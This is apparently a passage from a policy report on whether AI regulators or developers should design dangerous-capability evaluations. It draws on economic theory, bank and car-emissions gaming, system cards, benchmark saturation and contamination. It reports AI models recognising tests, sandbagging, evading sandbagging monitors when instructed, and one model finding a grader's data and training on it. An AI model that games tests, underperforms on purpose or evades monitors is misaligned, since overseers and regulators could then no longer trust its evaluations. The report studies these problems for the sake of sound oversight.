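In the worked example, suppose every provider has a test that passes all safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, and half of them also have a perfect test. If the regulator always uses the best test on offer, providers that have the perfect test will hide it, because offering it would cut their chance of approval from 73% to 70%. Gan and Li show that the regulator should commit in advance to a rule under which no applicant does worse by offering more tests. It could, for example, randomly refuse about 4% of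 the models that pass the weaker test, so that the chance of approval is 70% with either test. Providers would then have no reason to hide the better test, and the regulator's average gain would rise from 0.43 to about 0.56. Random refusals would be hard to defend in court, but longer reviews or larger safety margins for weaker tests might have a similar effect.

### Can a regulator design a test that resists gaming?

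A company can also tamper with the product being tested. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) analyses applicants that do this secretly, at a cost that rises with the size of the change. One of its examples is the "defeat device", software that makes a car run more cleanly during an emissions test than on the road.

If falsification is expensive enough, the regulator can still separate safe models from dangerous ones perfectly by setting the pass mark above the standard it cares about. Suppose a model is safe if its true safety score is 50 or more. Making a model look one point safer costs a tenth of what approval is worth, so no company will pay for more than ten points. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 60, a company whose model truly scores 52 will pay for the missing eight points, but one whose model truly scores 45 won't pay for fifteen. Every safe model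 passes and every dangerous one fails, although many of the scores are false.

This stops working when falsification costs little. If each point cost only a hundredth of the value of approval, even a pass mark of 100 would keep out almost no dangerous models. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the best test would then refuse some safe models and give some dangerous ones a chance of approval, which removes their makers' reason to cheat. If falsification costs nothing and the regulator can't detect it, the regulator learns nothing from any test.

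Training a model on known test questions probably costs very little compared with the value of releasing it. On this theory, an AI regulator would gain more from keeping its questions private and checking for tampering than from raising the pass mark.

A common suite with a separate limit for each risk may also let a provider pass by mixing non-compliant models at random. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that sees only a limited sample of a model's outputs and wants rules that deter every non-compliant provider without driving away any compliant one. It proves that no such rules exist if a random mix of non-compliant models can be compliant.

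Checklists often let a provider pass by mixing models that would each fail. Suppose a model may give dangerous help on at most 12% of biology questions and 12% of cyber questions. One model does so on 20% of the biology questions and 2% of the cyber questions, and another on 2% and 20%, so each breaks one limit. A service that sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, averages 11% on both and passes. The regulator could ban every result that such a mixture could produce, but that would also exclude a provider whose single model scored 11% on both. Singh and colleagues tested their theory on fairness and on models that rely on misleading features of the data, so its practical importance for dangerous capabilities is still unclear.

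### Banks that measure their own risk

The theory predicts that a company allowed to design its own test will choose one that favours it. Banking offers a good way to check this. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks can use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. Lower estimates reduce a bank's required capital, which is funding from shareholders that can absorb losses. Supervisors must approve each model before a bank uses it.

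Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the fact that German banks introduced the new system in stages. For several years, a bank's own estimates determined the required capital for some of its loans but had no effect on it for others. A firm might have one loan of each kind from two different banks, and both banks had to estimate the same chance that the firm would default within a year.

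For the same firm in the same year, the banks' estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. This cut the required capital for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. If the calculation had used actual default rates, required capital across all the loans under the banks' own models would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher. This increase may partly reflect honest forecasting errors, so the same-firm comparison is better evidence that incentives mattered.

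Other details fit the same explanation. The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. The underestimates were worse at banks short of capital, and capital requirements diverged further from actual losses where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves.

Banks' risk estimates were least reliable for loans made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated risk did not change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have simply lowered the estimates for their old loans. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives made the models themselves less reliable. Supervisors would have found this hard to spot because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

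This result is worse for the regulator than the persuasion model predicts. In that model, the regulator accounts for how the provider designed the test and never does worse than with no test. Bank supervisors instead applied a fixed formula to the banks' estimates, so each underestimate directly reduced the required capital. An AI regulator that only checked whether a company's score was below the company's own threshold would be just as vulnerable to underestimates.

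Behn and colleagues do not claim that the reform did more harm than good. The old rules applied the same capital charge to broad groups of loans, which penalised banks for holding safe ones. Banks that adopted the new system also increased their lending by about 9% compared with the others. In a later review, however, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules, such as leverage ratios, which limit a bank's borrowing without relying on its risk estimates. Supervisors can also require extra capital to make up for weaknesses in a bank's model, a practice Beyer and Kund examine in *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*. This extra capital resembles the Code's safety margin, except that the supervisor sets the amount.

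### Cars that did well in the laboratory

The other main prediction is that companies will learn to pass a common test without improving what it is meant to measure. For years, every car model sold in the EU took the same laboratory test, a fixed series of speeds and accelerations called the New European Driving Cycle. At first, the test's fuel consumption figures were used mainly to inform buyers. In 2007, the EU announced that it would limit the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as calculated from the same figures. If manufacturers had not changed their cars, they would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per vehicle.

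Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel-consumption figures with fuel-card records from about 266,000 drivers in the Netherlands. At the start of their data, cars used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. For cars released in 2014, the gap was almost 55%. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9. About 65% of the measured improvement since the policy began was false.

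The gap grew at all ten brands that Reynaert and Sallee compared. It still rose by a total of 34 to 46 percentage points after they allowed for several other explanations, including changes in the mix of cars and in driving conditions. Most of the drivers had company cars and may have driven differently from other people, but that would affect the size of the gap more than its growth.

Under the procedure, manufacturers could remove optional equipment to make a test car lighter, tape over its seams, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. They could also tune the engine to the exact speeds in the test. Outside laboratories ran the tests, but the manufacturers paid them.

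Every car faced the same driving cycle, but manufacturers could choose how to prepare the car and had financial influence over the laboratory, so the car case is not clear evidence against common tests. The AI equivalent would be a common set of tasks that let the provider choose the model version and control much of the elicitation. Reynaert and Sallee note that US rules specify the test car and the procedure much more explicitly. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, US manufacturers also do most of their own testing, but the agency audits the data and retests some vehicles.

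The test's history suggests that the stakes mattered. Before 2007, the gap mostly stayed between 12% and 20%, even though all manufacturers already faced the same test and its details were well known. The gap widened once fines and taxes depended on the result. Even then, about a third of the measured improvement was real, so the regulation had some effect.

In their simulations, Reynaert and Sallee also found that car buyers gained from the gaming overall, even those who believed the false figures. Cheating made compliance cheaper, and lower car prices more than made up for the misleading information. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. Users of AI might likewise welcome cheaper or earlier models that had passed a gamed test, while other people bore most of the risk.

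### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Loan defaults and fuel bills eventually exposed the errors in banking and car testing, but there is no similar record for most dangerous AI capabilities. If a company underestimated how much its model helps with biological weapons and years passed without an attack, observers could not tell whether the model was safe or the world had been lucky. Gaming of AI evaluations could therefore go unmeasured for longer and be harder to prove.

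Unlike a loan or a car, the model under test may also behave strategically. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between the tester and an AI whose goals may differ from the tester's. Such an AI could behave well during tests and differently once in use, if it could tell the two apart. It might then deceive the provider as well as the regulator, which would give them more reason to work together than a bank and its supervisor have.

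The regulator in the worked example also has more power than any AI regulator in the EU. A provider needs its approval to release each model, so the provider has to offer evidence strong enough to make the regulator 90% sure. Under the Code, a provider doesn't need approval, so a self-interested one could release a model on weaker evidence than the theory allows. But the AI Office oversees so few companies that it can examine each one's methods far more closely than a bank supervisor can check thousands of parameters.

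Unlike emissions and bad loans, dangerous abilities may also be close to something customers want. A model that is good at finding security flaws is useful to people who defend computer systems, and much of that skill also goes into ordinary programming. A company that trained its model to do badly on cyber tests might make the product worse, and some companies may want to advertise a high score. This raises the cost of falsification, which makes a test more reliable in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model. The protection is probably weaker for biological weapons, because few paying customers need the most dangerous knowledge and a company could suppress it during a test at little commercial cost.

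## What have developers' own choices of test produced?

Outsiders learn about developers' tests mostly from written safety policies and from system cards, the reports that companies publish when they release a model. The EU Code also requires fuller Model Reports, but these go to the AI Office. Several groups have compared the public documents to see what companies chose to test, how they tested and how much they disclosed. If the persuasion model is right, even a complete and truthful system card can mislead, because the company may have chosen a lenient test.

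### Who tests for what

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected what nine companies had published about their flagship models by 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. The counts below come from its evidence sheets.

| Reported for the flagship model | Companies | Out of nine |
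|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical tests | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 5 |
| Cyber tests, as part of a risk assessment | The same five | 5 |
| Tests of automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 4 |
| Separate tests of harmful manipulation | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 2 |
| At least one elicitation method | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | 5 |
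| Named outside testers before release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 4 |
| Controlled human uplift trial on that model | None | 0 |
| Independent review of the company's own evaluations | None | 0 |

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are not in the table. Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark about finding flaws in real software, but presented it as a measure of skill, while Anthropic uses the same benchmark to assess danger. A company may also run tests without publishing them, so a missing entry doesn't prove that it did no testing.

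In the index's previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that three of eight companies described their elicitation methods. Meta accounts for much of the progress since then. It reported nothing for Llama 4 but described several methods for its newer model, Muse Spark, including up to 30 attempts at each hacking task. Other companies became less open. In 2025, xAI and Z.ai told the institute that outsiders had tested their models. In 2026, xAI did not answer the survey, and Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

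Outside testing varied widely even among the leading developers. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber offence and alignment, while five named organisations tested GPT-5.5 and together covered biology, cyber offence and deception. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave testers at most three weeks of continuous access, less than the 20 business days the EU Code gives as an example. Both companies offer to pay their testers, though some of OpenAI's decline, and both say payment never depends on the findings. OpenAI makes the final decision on what its system cards report from outside tests. Its testers finished after employees across the company had started using the model.

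### Before or after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test each model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities that refusals would hide, and comparing the two results shows how well the safeguards work.

Their survey, now dated, covered six companies, and only OpenAI gave detailed results for both versions of a model (o1). Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but did not say how often that version still refused. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, even though customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. Meta published a single sentence about Llama 3.1 and CBRN weapons, without making clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of either kind of test.

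By mid-2026, testing without safeguards had become more common. The Future of Life Institute lists helpful-only or similar versions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It lists none for Google DeepMind, although that company's outside testers worked with the safety filters switched off. This is weaker access, because a model trained to refuse requests can still refuse them when the filters are off.

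Companies may also test capabilities and safeguards at different settings. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it measures capabilities at the model's maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit. It tests for disallowed content at the lowest setting available to users, because that covers most use. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader can't tell from these results how well the safeguards would hold when the model is at its most capable.

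### One virology test, two results

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked more closely at three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the biological and chemical tests in each with a checklist of 23 things an outside reader would need to know. For eight of these, at least one report did everything the checklist asked, and for another eight the best report did part of it. No report met any of the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what result would have disproved the report's conclusions.

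All three companies used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI had its models pick one correct answer to each question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated, which would have hidden a real improvement in a dangerous ability. However, SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so these results aren't evidence that OpenAI chose the easier version to make o3 look safer.

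Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The comparison slightly favors the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, but it gives a much clearer idea of the danger than Google's chart.

These three companies were already among the most open, so the rest of the industry probably reported less. A checklist also can't show whether a test was good. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation results, warns that developers may treat complete documentation as proof of quality. Some omissions have a good reason. Charnock and colleagues point out that full transcripts could reveal hazardous information, although companies could redact the parts that readers don't need.

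### What the written policies promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025 on how they would evaluate and manage severe risks. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine specified when or how often the company would run evaluations, and seven included a commitment to elicit the model's full abilities. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons. Every signatory of the EU Code must assess manipulation, but only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's policies listed it. Anthropic has since set thresholds for it too.

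*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, often because they used words like "severe" without measurable conditions.

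These scores measure how closely written commitments match a demanding ideal. They don't measure what companies do, so a company with a vague policy may still test its models well.

The policies also use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's uses a baseline without generative AI. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of novices could complete a step towards a weapon with the tools of 2021, 20% with competitors' models and 25% with a new model. The new model is 20 percentage points above the 2021 baseline but only 5 above competitors' models. If each new release added another 5 points, a company using its competitors as the baseline might never find a release dangerous, however many novices could complete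 the step.

Companies keep revising these policies. For example, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes new "Tracked Capability Levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. But in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found that companies rarely set numerical thresholds.

### Biological weapons in three system cards

Biological weapons are a good basis for comparing companies because nearly every policy covers them. The table shows how three companies tested their models for this risk in the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models.

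| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Needs safeguards against help with known weapons; below the threshold for novel ones | "High" but below "Critical" | Below the first critical level, and below the alert threshold that precedes it |
| Virology questions | Virology Capabilities Test | 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio | Virology Capabilities Test |
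| Other tests | Long virology tasks; evading checks on DNA orders; modelling and designing genetic sequences | Laboratory protocols; practical know-how; protein and DNA design | Laboratory and cloning questions; open questions tailored to different attackers |
| Expert testing | Nine biology and two chemistry experts probed the model | SecureBio and the US government's CAISI ran their own tests | Experts designed attack scenarios |
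| Human or other baseline | Expert scores | 19 people with PhDs on one test, 12 on another | What people can find on the web |
| Model version | Several snapshots, some helpful-only | Several pre-release versions | "Deep Think" mode; Google changed the model after the final tests and described the changes |

Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could give accurate information that an attacker could act on, but without enough detail for the critical stages. Anthropic's experts described Opus 4.7 in similar terms, as good at drawing together published research but weak at detailed protocols. Google concluded that its model was below its own threshold, while Anthropic decided it couldn't be confident that Opus 4.7 was below its first threshold, so it applied safeguards. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be the least dangerous of the three models, but the different verdicts could also reflect the thresholds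 or how cautious each company was.

The companies also reached their conclusions differently. OpenAI had set numerical thresholds in advance for some tests, and GPT-5.5 fell short of those for autonomous laboratory work and design. Google DeepMind relied on experts' overall judgement. In its earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, which the newer system card draws on, Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

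A reader therefore can't rank the three models. The three companies used different sets of virology questions, and the results for o3 and o1 show how much the version can affect scores. The institute lists no outside organisation that tested all three models on biology. Cyber offence is slightly easier to compare, because the UK institute tested both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Models from the same company are easier to rank. For example, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did worse than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on both tasks involving genetic sequences. But companies change their tests over time. Anthropic introduced a new test of RNA design with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on the later Mythos 5.1. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests after releasing GPT-6 Astra and added the new results to the system card (OpenAI, 2026).

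Comparing each model with its predecessor can also carry a mistake forward. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and chose Opus 5's safeguards on that basis. But Anthropic had been unusually unsure about Mythos 5. If it had underestimated that model's risk, it may have underestimated Opus 5's as well.

### Why companies want to write their own tests

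One reason to let companies design their own tests is that they have evidence that outsiders lack. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.7 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research partly because of how employees used the model in their daily work. An outside body could not easily turn that experience into a standard test, but it would also struggle to check Anthropic's conclusion.

Speed is another advantage. In August 2026 OpenAI spent a few days testing Astra, then an unreleased model, concluded one night that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and announced this straight away in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. A group of governments that first had to agree on new tasks would probably have taken longer.

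Companies have a weaker claim to expertise in weapons. They can hire specialists, as Meta did with SecureBio, Deloitte and others, to help with threat models and tests. But governments hold the classified knowledge, and the EU Code suggests that companies use substitute tests for classified material.

The best argument for tailored tests is that companies can write harder ones when shared benchmarks stop being informative. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the tasks in a subset of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, so a stronger model could score only slightly higher. Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, but it did much worse than Mythos Preview, and Cybench could not have shown how much worse.

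OpenAI had a similar experience with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a shared benchmark, so OpenAI built a newer set of tasks for internal use. While working on them, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. The ExploitBench score alone would not have revealed this ability. OpenAI later classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber offence.

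This strongly supports replacing old tests quickly, but it gives less reason for letting the company write the new ones, because an outside body with early access and enough skilled staff could have written them too. The UK institute, for example, built its own simulated networks.

### Is there evidence of bias?

The studies show clearly that companies' results are hard to compare, but they provide much less evidence that companies choose tests to make their models look safe. Outsiders may be unable to tell a deliberately lenient test from one that merely differs from other companies' tests.

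The study of German banks could detect bias because two banks had assessed the same borrower and only one of them gained from a low estimate. To do the same for AI, researchers would need many models that both the developer and an outsider had tested with equal access. They could then check whether the developers' scores were consistently lower than the outsiders', especially near thresholds that developers had reason to avoid crossing. None of these studies did this. SecureBio's retest of o3 comes closest, but it involved only one test and two models.

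Some of the gaps are what one would expect if companies were biased. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its evaluations, and some had weakened their safety policies without clearly explaining why. But gaps could have other explanations, such as an honest company skipping an expensive uplift trial for a minor release.

Companies have also published some unwelcome results, which is evidence that their choices of test are not simply biased. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same label to all three models in the family, including the cheapest. Meta found that Muse Spark without safeguards met the company's threshold for high chemical and biological risk.

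However, these findings may have done the companies fairly little harm, since they could still release the models with extra safeguards. A high cyber score may even be good advertising. Borderline cases are more informative when the stricter verdict would hurt the company's business.

Anthropic recently placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel biological weapons, while acknowledging that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty", because it thought the model could not yet replace the rare experts such work requires. An impartial assessor could have made the same decisions, but so could a company that wanted to avoid the cost of stricter safeguards.

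## What goes wrong when every model takes the same test?

A common evaluation suite would deal with the main complaint about companies' own tests, which is that nobody can compare the results. But it may leave out the abilities that matter or quickly become too easy, and its questions may leak into training data. Models may also recognise the test, and a procedure that suits one model may suit another badly. A flaw in a common suite distorts the results for every model, not just those of one company.

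### Tests that miss the risk

The quickest way to build a common suite would be to adopt benchmarks that most developers already use. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) worked out how much of the EU Code such a suite would cover. They reviewed what five leading developers had published, chose five established benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert questions. Together the six contain 194,955 questions, mostly on general knowledge and social bias.

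Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, labelled each question according to which of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine propensities (tendencies, such as making up facts) it tested. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of its four main risks, so Prandi and colleagues decided this themselves. A question can count towards several risks.

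| Risk | Questions that touch on it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 |

Even these shares overstate the coverage. Nearly all of the 88% for manipulation comes from questions on made-up facts and social bias. Of the 844 questions counted under loss of control, 813 come from a category about conflict with human values, and most of those are exam questions on ethical theories. No question tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

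These figures are a good reason not to build a safety suite from general benchmarks. They don't show whether better tests exist, because the study left out specialised ones such as SecureBio's, which two of the five developers already used. Specialised tests have gaps too. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes existing biosecurity benchmarks as often small or narrow.

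The remedy is to write tests for the purpose. Prandi and colleagues suggest either one balanced benchmark built around the Code's list or a collection of specialised ones. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends matching tasks to the successive steps on a path to harm, so that the combined results indicate whether a model could complete them all. Someone has to decide what that path is, and under a common suite every company would have to use the same one, even if it was wrong.

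A common suite can also test only for threats its writers have thought of. A company that had to pass it might spend less on looking for others, so the suite would probably need to be combined with some open-ended testing, which the Code already requires.

### Hard tests that become easy

Cybench, 40 professional-level hacking tasks from the institutes' joint exercises, shows how quickly a difficult test can become saturated. Anthropic reported its models' average single-attempt success rates, and later corrected them after finding that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong.

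| Model | Released | First reported score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 79% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 100% |

The corrected scores cover 35 of the tasks and the original scores cover 37, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, Cybench probably left little room for higher scores by November 2025, and the grading errors partly hid this. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that the test no longer gave enough information about the leading models.

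A test becomes uninformative well before models reach 100%. Item response theory, a statistical method, places the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers on a single scale. In its simplest version, the information a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving it, and is greatest when *p* is 50%. A task that the model solves 95% of the time is about a fifth as informative as one it solves half the time, and a task it solves 99% of the time is about a twenty-fifth as informative.

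Other cyber tests have become too easy just as quickly. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, helped by extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI security testing, so it benefits if public tests look weak, but the Cybench scores support his claim.

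Keeping a test private does not prevent saturation. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 saturated the UK institute's test suite, which includes private tasks. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other on questions about working with dangerous human pathogens, so the results do little to show which model is the most dangerous.

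When a test saturates, every new model scores above the threshold and looks dangerous, so the test can no longer be used to clear any of them. For example, Anthropic had a set of research tasks on which a score below 0.6 was strong evidence that a model could not replace an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, Opus 4.6 0.612 and Mythos Preview 0.65.

Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could not do the job. For Opus 4.6, it asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their area, given three months of work on its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. When Anthropic spoke to the last five, each either had been using an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on employees' daily experience and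 admitted that it was "inherently difficult" to make the basis for this judgement clear. It later relied partly on employees' experience for Opus 4.7 too.

A regulator with a legal threshold of 0.6 would have had to restrict all three models or ignore its own test, while Anthropic could change its method from one release to the next. But a company that wanted to avoid stricter safeguards would also abandon a test once its models exceeded the threshold. If a regulator had fixed the threshold, the company would at least have to argue its case to the regulator.

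A test can stay useful for longer if its scores have no upper limit. In another of Anthropic's tests, models have to speed up the code that trains a small language model. Opus 4.5 made it about 17 times faster, Opus 4.6 34 times and Mythos Preview 52 times. All three were far above the threshold of four times, but their scores still showed which model was better. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends making cyber tests harder by adding active defenders, which most practice networks lack.

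Harder tests can also saturate quickly. Anthropic now reports results on newer cyber benchmarks, including ExploitBench, on which OpenAI's Astra has already scored 100%.

### Questions that leak into training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include questions from a public test, whether from the test's own site, research papers or discussions. A model can then score well by memorizing the answers. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites evidence that fairly small amounts of leaked material can raise scores, even with rephrased questions, so deleting exact copies isn't enough.

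Leaks can also happen later in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes recent audits of an AI agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements its instructions had never mentioned. Its predecessor never did. The agent kept following these requirements even after researchers changed the task to contradict them.

Agents may even find the answers during the test. When Anthropic runs Humanity's Last Exam, it blocks a list of websites where its models might look up the answers. In a forecasting task, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had located the grader's data and trained its forecasting program on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores.

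Researchers measure contamination in several ways:

- They give a model a few questions from a test and let it continue. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tried this with 20 benchmarks and four public models, and some models wrote out other complete questions from the same test, with the answers.
- They look inside the model for signs that it has seen a question before. *Excess Separability* (2026) compares the model's accuracy on the quarter of the questions that look most familiar with its accuracy on the quarter that look least familiar. Easy questions are more likely to be online, so the comparison has to adjust for difficulty. The method is too noisy to give a verdict on any single question.
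- They contaminate a model on purpose and see how much its score rises.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) took this last approach with a small model and six tests, mostly in mathematics. After training on 15,000 clean examples, the model scored 42.5% on average. When the training data included three copies of all six tests, it scored 53.3%. Its score rose from 22% to 40% on one competition test but did not change on another. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 61.2%, so adding the leaked questions raised the average score more than half as much as using 80 times as much clean data. The contamination was deliberate and heavy, and an accidental leak would probably have a smaller effect.

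*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that hard questions, which specialists write and fewer people share, are less likely to leak than easy ones. Most of the useful information in an old test may therefore come from a handful of hard questions that few people have seen.

When questions from a dangerous-capability test leak accidentally, the model looks more dangerous than it is. This false alarm hurts the company but is less worrying than a missed danger. To correct the scores, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes counting every leaked question as wrong. That is a cautious way to avoid exaggerating a model's skill, but in a dangerous-capability test it could hide a real ability. Removing the leaked questions would be safer.

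A more serious problem is that a company that wanted a low score would train its model to do badly on the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that researchers use a public set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards to check methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. A company could use such a method to remove only the knowledge that a common test covers. The economic theory implies that if enough dangerous models passed this way, a pass would no longer justify approval. The contamination experiments measure only how far scores can rise, so it's unclear how far a company could lower them without making the model worse at useful work.

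Testers can look for both kinds of distortion by including material that was not used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the model resists prompts designed to get round its refusals. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. If Astra had resisted only the familiar half, OpenAI would have known that the model had learned the test rather than the general skill.

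### Models that recognise the test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in each. It could hide an ability by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or take risks in a simulation that it would avoid in real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from ordinary use. Each model read 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use, and answered questions such as whether the interaction seemed to have arisen naturally. If one record of each kind is picked at random, the best model (Claude Opus 4.6) would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The weakest models would do so 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Among the closed models, each company's newest model was its best at this.

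Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, because a model may never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning gives a lower limit, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception, it found such mentions in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort, and in 51% at Astra's highest effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI says testers can treat such results much like those from a contaminated test.

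Apollo was testing behaviour, but a capability test goes wrong only if the model also performs worse on purpose. Astra appears able to do that. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform, it could evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. Because the model was following instructions, this is evidence that it can underperform on purpose, not that it tends to.

Models can probably recognise a widely known test more easily. Papers about it, sample tasks and discussions of how earlier models did may end up in training data, so a model could learn the format even if developers had removed the exact questions. A mandatory suite would also present the same instructions to every model, perhaps for years. This argument is plausible but not established, since Li and colleagues did not compare public tests with hidden ones.

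Writing a new test doesn't solve the problem either. The UK institute wrote a new simulation for Astra about attacks on other people's software. The model often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the set-up.

More realistic tests should help. OpenAI took more than 54,000 coding tasks that its employees had given its models and had Astra redo the final step of each with simulated tools. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, well below the rate in Apollo's tests, although the tasks and methods differed too much for an exact comparison. An outside body would need the company's records to copy this approach. The approach would also work less well for biological weapons, because employees' ordinary requests don't include help with building them.

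### One procedure for different models

Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its context, prompts and tools. A fixed procedure may therefore underestimate what a model with a new design can do.

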